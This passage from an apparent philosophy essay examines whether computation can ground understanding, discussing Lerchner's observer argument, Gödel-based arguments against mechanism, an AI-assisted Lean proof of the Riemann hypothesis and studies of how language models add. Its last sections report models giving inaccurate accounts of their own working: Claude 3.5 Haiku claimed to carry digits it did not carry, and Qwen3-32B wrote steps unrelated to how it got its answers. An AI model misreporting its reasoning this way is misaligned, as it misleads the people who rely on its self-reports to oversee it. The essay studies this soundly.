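4. Therefore there is no computation without a conscious agent.
5. Therefore computation can't be what makes anything conscious.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own. But he distinguishes this from "alphabetization", the act of counting a whole range of voltages as the symbol "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but the computational description ignores it. He thinks the same is true of neural networks, because computers store their seemingly continuous vectors as numbers from a finite set. Even an analogue clock tells the time only because people take certain angles of its hands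 to mean three o'clock.

His main illustration is a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. One person may read the sequence as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock-market prices. This shows that the voltages don't determine what they represent, but not that a person has to group them into symbols. In a digital circuit, the next transistor may respond in the same way to 4.8 and 5.1 volts, and differently to 0.2 volts, even if nobody has ever thought of the first two voltages as a symbol.

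Line 5 also does not follow from line 4 if computation merely has to come from conscious agents, since children come from conscious parents and are conscious themselves. Lerchner needs the stronger claim that for a process to be a computation is just for somebody to read it in a certain way, which his critics deny.

### Labels and mechanisms

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, replied in June that labels depend on observers but causal organisation doesn't. They agree with Lerchner that nothing about a sequence of voltages makes it a melody and not a list of prices. But they think he has run together three things that people do when they describe a machine:

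- They give its states names, such as "1" or "middle C".
- They decide where the machine ends, which of its variables to consider and which changes to test.
- They find the level of detail at which its states affect one another in the most informative way.

Swapping the names "0" and "1" throughout doesn't change our predictions about the machine's voltages, but a poor choice of variables can make those predictions wrong. Suppose the circuit switches at 2.5 volts, but an engineer classes everything below 4.9 volts as low. The engineer will expect 4.8 volts to have the same effect as 0.2 volts, and a simple test will show that it doesn't. Ma and Kanai admit that scientists need a theory to choose a machine's boundary and variables. They claim only that once scientists have made these choices and have a criterion for choosing the level of detail, the machine's own behaviour determines which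 level is right. The choice of criterion also depends on theory.

Ma and Kanai propose two tests for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. The property must stay the same when we rename the machine's states, and it must show up in how the machine's parts would respond if we changed some of them. The second test excludes a machine that only looks up stored answers. For example, changing the carry between two stages of an adder changes the answer in a predictable way, but a memory chip that stores the same 256 answers has no carry to change.

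This seems the right reply to Lerchner. Anyone describing a mountain range has to decide where one mountain stops and the next begins. That decision may be partly arbitrary, but the rock was there before anyone described it, and the height of the summit is not arbitrary.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against this kind of reply. They mainly target mechanistic accounts of computation, such as Piccinini's, on which a computer is a physical mechanism with the function of computing. Some mechanists require each part of a computational model to correspond to something in the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto think this makes the models better descriptions of the mechanism, but still only descriptions. They also reply to the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who holds that natural selection gives brains their computational functions. They argue that selection favours mechanisms that help animals survive,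 but doesn't determine whether a high voltage is read as 1 or 0. They conclude that computation is a description of nature rather than something that happens in it.

Bishop and Nasuto also make a more general argument. Two physically different machines can run the same program, so the program must be an abstract type that they share, and Bishop and Nasuto infer that someone has to decide which machines belong to that type. They use this argument against Kanai, who had written that a map needs a mapmaker but a mechanism doesn't. They accept that voltages affect one another whether or not anybody is watching, but reply that the right causal organisation, on which Kanai says consciousness depends, is also an abstract type.

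This argument would also make metabolism depend on an observer. Bacteria and elephants both stay alive by metabolism, although they are physically very different, so having a metabolism is a type in the same sense. But bacteria had metabolisms for billions of years before there were biologists to classify them. Bishop and Nasuto can't reject this reply, because they believe that consciousness depends on metabolism or something equivalent, and that this is a real physical property. If organisms can share a kind of organisation without an interpreter, so can computers.

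Their point about high and low voltages holds, but it is less damaging than they suggest. A room's temperature is 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit, and the choice of scale doesn't change the temperature itself. Similarly, whether we call a gate "and" or "or" may depend on a convention, but that convention doesn't change how the gate's output depends on its inputs.

### From consciousness to understanding

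Lerchner, Ma and Kanai, and Bishop and Nasuto write mainly about consciousness, but the worry about observers applies at least as well to understanding. Anyone who reads a voltage as "1" must already grasp what "1" means. If machines computed only because people read them this way, explaining the grasp of meaning by computation would be circular, whether or not the readers were conscious. The replies apply equally well to understanding. If causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, a computationalist can try to explain understanding in terms of that organisation without circularity.

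Lerchner's view leaves more room for machine understanding than for machine consciousness. He accepts that a robot with sensors and motors can connect its internal symbols with things in the world, which Searle denied, but he thinks the robot lacks meaning that it experiences. Grasping meaning is different from having experiences, so a robot without experiences might still have some of what grasping meaning requires. Lerchner would resist this, because he thinks that concepts come from experience. In his view, a program that groups red things together has only a "compressed address" for them, not the concept of red. This is plausible for red but much less plausible for "uranium" or "plus", since people can understand these words without sharing any particular experience.

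Chalmers's definition of implementation also fits understanding better than experience. He mentions a difficulty about experience raised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If somebody blocks a connection in a part of a system that is currently idle, the system may no longer implement the same automaton, because it would now respond differently to some inputs that it isn't receiving. Yet it is hard to believe that this could change what the system is experiencing. Understanding doesn't raise this difficulty, because it is partly a matter of what someone could do. A Hungarian in dreamless sleep still knows Hungarian. Similarly, if an injury meant that Jones would answer 5 whenever a sum contained a 7, she would have lost part of her grasp of addition even if nobody asked her such a question.

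For a similar reason, Ma and Kanai's doubts about chatbots don't carry over directly. The activity that produces each word in a standard language model is brief, and little of it continues from one conversation to the next. This may matter if consciousness needs a continuing process. But the trained parameters remain, so the model can still use a word correctly in later conversations.

The gate is more of a problem for theories of understanding than for theories of consciousness. According to Ma and Kanai, nothing that changes when we rename a machine's states can matter to consciousness. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns an "and" gate into an "or" gate, so on their view it can't matter to consciousness which of the two the gate computes. A theory of consciousness can accept this without losing much, but a theory of understanding has to explain how understanding "and" differs from understanding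 "or".

A computationalist can look for the difference between "and" and "or" in how a whole system uses the word. Suppose a robot accepts the sentence "It is raining and it is cold", and so fetches an umbrella. That makes sense if "and" means and. If it meant or, the robot would have no particular reason to fetch the umbrella, since it might only be cold. A critic could still relabel the robot's states and say that it has rejected "It is dry or it is warm". But anyone who rejects that sentence thinks that it is raining and cold, so the relabeling is harmless because the robot has the same opinion about the weather under both descriptions. However, this answer depends on rain and umbrellas as well as on the program, so it isn't available to anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for understanding.

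## Whether mathematical insight exceeds any algorithm

Searle accepted that a machine could give perfect answers and denied only that it would understand them. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose doubted that a machine could give perfect answers at all. Using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, they argued that for every machine there is some truth of arithmetic that a person can see and the machine can't prove. If they were right, people don't think by running a program, regardless of what determines which program a machine is running or what its symbols mean.

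### How Gödel built his sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and syntactic rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic leaves some sentence of arithmetic undecided, because it can prove neither the sentence nor its negation. One of the two must be true, so there is a truth that the system can't prove. (Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency. As Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the logician J. Barkley Rosser later found a way to do without the extra assumption.)

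Gödel's sentence amounts to "The system can't prove this sentence". Arithmetic has no words for "prove" or "this sentence", so Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as computers store text as numbers. Whether one number is the code of a proof of the formula with another number is then a matter of calculation, like whether 8 is divisible by 4. Some formulas have a gap, such as "x is even", and we can fill the gap with the formula's own code number. If the code number of "x is even" is 1000, we get "1000 is even". The construction then goes like this:

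1. Write, in the notation of arithmetic, the formula "No number is the code of a proof of what we get by filling the gap in formula x with x."
2. This formula has a gap too, and a code number. Call the number g.
3. Fill the gap with g. The result, G, is "No number is the code of a proof of what we get by filling the gap in formula g with g."

The formula in line 1 is g, and G is the result of filling its gap with g. So G is true if and only if the system doesn't prove G.

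Suppose the system did prove G. Some number would then be the code of that proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation, which would disprove G and make the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds aren't machines:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting points, so whatever it can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
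2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom doesn't answer the argument, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because the rule for adding them is part of the machine, and the machine as a whole still has a Gödel sentence.

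Turing had objected that a person can beat one machine in this way but can't beat all of them at once. Lucas thought it was enough to beat one. The mechanist first names a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do. He agreed that machines might outdo people in almost every other respect.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally adopts some unproved sentences and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine chooses the sentences at random, it may adopt a false one that never leads to a contradiction, and if it chooses them by a rule, Gödel's method applies to the rule. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) supports Lucas by extending Gödel's theorems to systems that can retract assertions, as long as they eventually settle on what they assert.

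### What the person can see

Lucas is much less convincing on line 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional too, because the reasoning behind it is ordinary arithmetic once proofs have code numbers. But the machine can't prove that its system is consistent. If it could, it could combine that proof with the conditional to prove G, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the person has an advantage only if they know that the machine's system is consistent. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

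Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic shows how hard it is to know whether a formal system is consistent. Suppose an admirer of Frege had known Gödel's method before Bertrand Russell's letter revealed that the system was inconsistent. The admirer would have believed the system was consistent, constructed its Gödel sentence and declared the sentence true. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the system proved every sentence, including that one. The Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that the system doesn't prove it, so it would have been false.

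Lucas admitted that nobody can prove consistency absolutely, but argued that people are consistent in the sense that matters. They do contradict themselves, but they give up a contradiction when they notice it, so he compared their contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. But Frege was consistent in this sense too, and his system still contained a contradiction. Kripke would also have asked what makes the contradictions malfunctions and not part of the program. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Turing had instead thought that the obvious way round Gödel's theorem was to stop expecting a thinking machine to be consistent.

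Putnam raised another difficulty in 1995, which Buechner (2020) describes in *Using Kreisel’s Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*. A program that matched a person's mind might be so long that nobody could read it in a lifetime. The person could not then prove that the program was consistent. Neither could the program, so Gödel's theorem would reveal no difference between them.

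### Penrose and the assumption of soundness

Putnam was replying to Penrose, who had revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes the conclusion of his main argument, which is roughly that mathematicians don't discover truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. They could still be using a procedure too complicated for anybody to know that it is sound. Penrose found that hard to believe, because mathematicians seem to know what they are doing and don't feel that they are blindly following an unfathomable algorithm. But children speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and they don't feel that they are following an algorithm either.

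Penrose also had a cleverer argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a program. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes its key step. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all the mathematics I could ever establish.
2. I know that my own reasoning is sound. So if I am F, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. If I am F, F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ can't prove it.
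4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and F′ can prove whatever I can work out from that supposition.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

If this argument works, it doesn't matter how long F is. Its weak point is line 2. Chalmers argued in a 1995 review that the assumption that we know ourselves to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines. In a simplified version of his argument, Jones knows that she proves only truths, and she considers the sentence "Jones can't prove this sentence". If she could prove it, it would be true, and then she couldn't prove it. She concludes that she can't prove it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has just proved it.

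Nobody in this story is a machine, so denying that Jones is one wouldn't remove the contradiction. It is better to give up the assumption that she knows that everything she can prove is true. She presumably trusts each of her proofs, but she can do that without knowing that everything she can prove is true, just as an author can believe every statement in a long book and still expect a mistake somewhere.

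Logicians have also tried to restrict the words "true" and "provable" in a way that avoids such paradoxes but preserves Penrose's argument. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro concluded in 2003 that the usual restrictions either block the argument or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a system in which both words can apply to sentences that themselves contain them, as the argument requires, and found that the argument fails there too. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, proved that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considered the resulting argument implausible. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians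 aren't fully convinced by Lucas or Penrose, though they disagree about where the mistake is.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than either of them. In a 1951 lecture, he argued only that either the human mind can do mathematics that no finite machine can, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both are true.

To prove this, suppose that the first alternative is false, so that some machine produces exactly the mathematical truths that people could ever prove. Everything it produces is true, so its system is consistent and has a true Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove. People can prove only what the machine can, so they can't prove that sentence either.

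Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner agrees in a sense, since he shows that it follows from natural principles about truth and provability. He also reports results by William Reinhardt and Tim Carlson showing that the first alternative doesn't follow from the same principles, which seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. Gödel believed the first alternative but didn't think he could prove it. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes him as saying that if it were false, the mind would be a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning", a consequence that a computationalist can accept.

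The human mind in Gödel's disjunction must be an idealised one that never dies, tires or makes mistakes, because no actual person outdoes every machine. In *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the Gifford Lectures, Putnam recalled reasoning that since people live for a limited time, a Turing machine could predict everything they say and do, as accurately as other people can perceive it. He came to think this proved little about minds, since it is true of any physical system with a limited lifetime. Even so, it means that Lucas and Penrose also need the idealised mind.

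Kripke's puzzle makes it doubtful whether there are facts about what a mind with unlimited time would prove. If no fact about Jones determines what she would answer with a brain the size of the universe, none determines what she would prove with unlimited time either. Lucas similarly assumed that each machine, as long as it doesn't wear out, corresponds to one definite formal system, but Kripke denied that any physical fact makes this so. Koellner also says he is sceptical about the terms of the debate, though he is willing to accept them for the sake of argument.

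### Putnam's other use of Gödel

Although Putnam rejected the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, he used Gödel's ideas against functionalism himself. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014), in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, explain that arguments like his aim to show that even if the mind is a machine, nobody could ever establish that a proposed description of the machine was right. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that people can prove something a machine can't, which Putnam didn't make.

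Putnam's argument resembles the paradox about Jones. Suppose psychologists produce a program meant to list every conclusion it is reasonable to accept. If the program lists the sentence "The program doesn't list this sentence", it has listed a falsehood. Anyone who is justified in trusting the program can work this out and reasonably conclude that the program doesn't list the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so the program omits a reasonable conclusion. Putnam inferred that human reasoning can go beyond any formal description of it.

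Buechner objects that Putnam's argument faces a dilemma. Gödel's second theorem only shows that a system can't prove its own consistency with mathematical certainty. If the theorem doesn't apply to some other good methods of inquiry, psychologists can use those. They would test a model of human memory on people, for example, and would hardly expect mathematical certainty about it. In *Representation and Reality*, Putnam therefore claimed that the theorem applies to all our methods of inquiry, so that we can't establish their consistency with any degree of credibility. But then it also applies to the methods he used to reach this conclusion, so we have no reason to trust them, and Hensel and Miłkowski conclude that the proof succeeds if and only if it fails.

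Putnam might answer that people are entitled to rely on their methods without first establishing that those methods are consistent. This is plausible, since everyone relies on arithmetic that way. But if so, functionalists can reasonably accept a description of the mind whose consistency they can't establish, provided that experiments support it well.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Most people who doubted that machines could have mathematical insight did so because they had noticed that computers could calculate and check while people had the ideas, not because of Gödel. That observation stopped being a good reason for doubt in 2026.

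The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In its simplest version, it states that the number of primes up to n differs from a certain simple estimate by not much more than the square root of n. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, rather than an ordinary paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was 60,000.

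The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

- Lean's standard library states the hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library.
- Several independent proof checkers accept every step.

Alpöge contributed considerably to the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge guided the model for months, and thinks it couldn't have found the proof alone. But according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge says he pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of steps. Other results needed less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*,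 mentions 377 that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is no longer plausible that machines can only check and calculate while people supply the ideas.

None of this refutes Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people at most things and claimed only that each consistent machine has its own Gödel sentence. The Riemann hypothesis isn't the Gödel sentence of Lean, since Lean can prove it. Any proof that exists in Lean can be found by a simple program that writes out every possible string of Lean code in order of length and checks each one, though far too slowly to be practical. The surprise was that a machine helped to find a proof of the hypothesis within months. If Claude had failed, that wouldn't have supported Lucas either.

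The checking does, however, illustrate the problem with line 3 of Lucas's argument. Lucas needs people to see that a system is consistent, and mathematicians don't simply see this about Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He still expected the proof to stand, partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. Two of the checkers that the volunteers used come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. But those proofs assume set theory, and by Gödel's second theorem set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

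So at some point mathematicians have to trust a system without proof that it is trustworthy. Buechner reports that Penrose has more recently said much the same, arguing that we can accept a system's Gödel sentence if we trust the system. Buechner replies that Penrose would then have to show that a machine can't also trust a system. That seems right, and it is hard to see how Gödel's theorem could help him show this.

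### Solving a problem and understanding it

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics will accumulate answers without the understanding that used to come with them.

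The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the medallists that understanding is what matters but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no individual can fully absorb it. Different people do understand different parts of that proof, because people wrote them, but it isn't yet clear how many parts of the Riemann proof anybody understands.

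The medallists worry about what people will understand, and by "understanding" they mean knowing why a theorem is true, which is more than knowing what it means. A teenager can learn what the Riemann hypothesis implies about primes and have no idea why it is true. So the fact that nobody can yet explain the proof is no evidence that Claude doesn't grasp what "prime" means. The proof isn't conclusive evidence that it does, either, since the very stupid program would eventually have printed a proof too. But the program would have needed billions of years and Claude had months, so something in Claude must have distinguished promising steps from the vast number that lead nowhere. To find out whether that involved grasping what a prime is, we would have to look at how Claude found the steps, because the finished proof would be the same either way.

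## Whether language models follow rules

Adding two numbers is much simpler than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers have been able to look quite closely at how language models do it. Whether they have found models following rules depends partly on what that means. Three things are easy to run together:

- The output fits the rule. The memory chip with 256 stored answers matches the four-bit adder, but nothing in it adds.
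- A mechanism carries the rule out. The adder works out each column and passes on the carry, so its answer comes from the steps of column addition.
- The rule serves as a standard for correction. Jones writes 115 for 68 + 57, looks again, sees that she forgot to carry and changes her answer to 125.

Either of these can occur without the other. Jones was trying to keep the rule but had broken it before she looked again. When intact, the adder always gives answers that fit addition modulo 16, but it cannot check them.

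### Dreyfus's regress

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that intelligence could consist entirely of following rules. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was roughly that a rule applies only in certain situations, so anyone who uses it has to recognise those situations. If recognising them takes another rule, they also have to recognise when that rule applies, and so on without end. At some point people must simply see what a situation calls for. The programs of the time had only the rules that programmers had written for them, so Dreyfus expected them to fail whenever something unforeseen happened.

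Even column addition has this problem. The rule "Add the digits in each column" doesn't help someone who can't tell which digits form a column. The columns are obvious on squared paper, but finding them takes some care in a line of text where one number has 41 digits and the other has 38. Unlike Kripke, Dreyfus took for granted which rule someone is following and asked how they get from the rule to an action.

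Trained networks largely avoid the regress, because nobody gives them explicit rules for the task and they respond without consulting any. The computer does execute explicit instructions for multiplying the network's numbers together, but its circuits don't have to interpret them. The way a trained network responds is closer to Dreyfus's picture of human skill than to the programs he attacked. Dreyfus was more hopeful about networks, though he doubted that they would extend what they had learned to new cases as people do.

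The regress becomes relevant again when someone states a rule in the prompt and asks a model to apply it. The model then has to turn the wording of the rule into steps, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Models that are told what to do

Barman and colleagues ran such tests on ten open models. These were smaller than the leading models of late 2026, with at most 70 billion parameters, and had no tools such as calculators. In one test, a model read a school word problem in which Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write a formula for her income with letters for the quantities, such as (a − b − c) × d. Then it had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

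There were 214 such pairs. The table gives the results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 32 and 8 billion parameters.

| Second problem of each pair | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Solved with the model's own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Solved with its own formula, largest number 13 digits long | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The models were almost equally good at getting answers, but their scores were 15 points apart when they had to use their own formulas. A test that counted only answers would not have shown this gap. The fall in the last row is weaker evidence about formulas, because the arithmetic had become too hard for Qwen3-32B. It still solved only 45.3% when the researchers gave it the same long numbers, labelled in the same way but without a formula.

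Another test was about addition itself. The prompt contained a rule and told the model to write down the state of the sum at every step:

1. Add the last digits of the two numbers, plus any carry.
2. Put the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, and keep the new carry.
3. Remove the last digit from each number and start again. When nothing is left, put any remaining carry in front.

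To add 95 and 17, the model should add 5 and 7 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1. It should then add 9, 1 and the carried 1 to get 11, write 1 and carry 1. Writing the final carry gives 112.

Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but 39% of 35-digit ones. Occasional slips at a steady rate would produce most of that drop. If the chance of getting through five digits without a slip is 0.9, the chance of getting through seven such groups is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0% over the same range, which a steady rate of slips wouldn't explain.

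The written steps are stronger evidence that Qwen3-32B was not following the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. (According to an appendix, even looser scoring yields no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.) Across sums of all lengths, 49.4% of the carries it wrote were right, about the same as if it had always written 0. For 55900 + 40560, it put a 0 in front of the answer at every step, ended with a line that implied 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460.

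So most of the correct sums must have come from some process other than the one on the page. A pupil who has to use a new method may do the sum the old way and fill in the boxes afterwards, which shows the pupil can add but hasn't followed the instructions. Qwen3-32B didn't use the rule as a standard either, since it left 100000 and 96460 side by side without going back. It might have noticed the mismatch if the researchers hadn't switched off the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can write before answering.

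### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on sums with up to 20 digits in each number. It got 76% of such sums right, but none with 21 to 24 digits. They then trained it with an extra signal that marked which column each digit belonged to. With the signal, it got 92% right within the range of its training, 73% with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24. The signal shows only which digits go together, which the rule for column addition presupposes, and contains nothing about carrying.

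The two versions learned from the same kind of sums and continued differently, so the sums alone can't have determined the continuation. Kripke's puzzle about quus starts from a similar fact, but he asked what makes one continuation correct, and an experiment can only show which one a network will produce.

Larger models also had trouble with long sums until recently. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. All the models that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. In most of their mistakes, the three named models either lined up the digits wrongly or made a carrying error when a column came to exactly 9 or 10. Unlike a person adding by columns, GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because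 it processes digits in groups of three.

Those models are now out of date. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave newer ones 220 problems and allowed up to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. They got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

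People would do worse. If Jones gets one column in a thousand wrong, her chance of adding two 1,000-digit numbers correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't know how to add. Like people, models do better if they can write things down. Few people could multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can do this more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but five-digit numbers are too hard for frontier models without it.

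Failure on long sums proves little, but a model that reliably multiplies 20-digit numbers cannot have memorized all the answers. There are nearly 10^40 pairs of such numbers, far too many for any network to store their products. The model must be using some more general procedure, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one.

### Inside a model that is adding

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models doing arithmetic with small numbers, up to 1,000 in the case they studied most. They focused on individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network, and found that many responded to some pattern in the problem. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because 226 is even. Each neuron makes certain answers slightly more likely, and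 the model answers 158 because their combined effect makes it the most likely.

To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons that responded to a particular pattern. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. Then, for each problem, they switched off neurons for several of the patterns it contained. This did much more harm than switching off the same number of neurons for patterns it didn't contain. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a table of memorised answers nor a single algorithm like column addition.

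Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the answer's rough size, while another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. The part of the network that handles 6 + 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to 36 + 59 would not help date a journal, so this part does something more general.

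The best evidence for a general procedure comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. It doesn't seem to count around a circle of twelve months, although it does represent the months in a circular arrangement.

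The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the network's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied a state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum but converted it to a month incorrectly.

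Much of the adding depends on only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. When the researchers switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they left these on and switched off all the others in that layer, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that track the remainder after dividing the sum by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of the neurons, for example, track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model's answers shift towards neighbouring numbers.

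This makes the contrast between heuristics and algorithms less sharp. "The answer is even" is only a clue, but a complete set of such clues can determine one number as reliably as column addition does. A procedure doesn't have to be the one taught in schools to count as adding. But these experiments used small numbers, and they don't show how a leading model adds thousand-digit numbers when it can write out its working.

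A network can contain the information a rule requires without using it to follow the rule. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, read the carries in a sum from the internal activity of a model called Olmo-3-7B. If the model used the carries as column addition does, changing a carry from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit of the answer and leave the others unchanged. One method of changing the carry produced this result in none of 64 attempts, and another in at most 12.5% of cases. Dalton allows that the carry may be spread through the network in a form that these methods can't alter. But until someone finds a way to alter it, there is no good evidence that this model adds by carrying.

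### The model's own account

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic found no sign that it had done so. The company suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but have to learn to do arithmetic without them.

People also sometimes explain an answer in a way that justifies it but doesn't describe how they reached it. Jones knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, but if a child asks how she got it, she may add up seven eights. Claude's explanation likewise gave a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, but it was a false account of what had happened inside the network. So we can't find out which rule a model is carrying out just by asking it, though a false explanation doesn't show that it is carrying out no rule.

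The steps a language model writes out are sometimes part of how it reaches an answer, rather than an account produced afterwards. Dalton made Olmo ignore some of its own written statements as it continued a sum. In the fully trained version, statements about carries affected what came next more than randomly chosen ones did. The model was using these statements much as a person uses a small 1 written above the next column. Qwen3-32B's steps looked much the same, so a reader couldn't have told from the writing alone whether the model was using them.

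### Which answers are mistakes?

Mohsenvand's work bears on whether better experiments could answer Kripke's sceptic, because it comes as close as anyone has to a complete check. In Sketchpad, a small network does arithmetic on a sheet of squares, reading only three squares at a time. It supplies a digit, a carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes them down and moves on. The network can encounter only 2,446 different views, 242 of them for addition. Mohsenvand tested every one and proved that a network that gets them all right will be right for numbers of any length, as long as the ordinary program works correctly.

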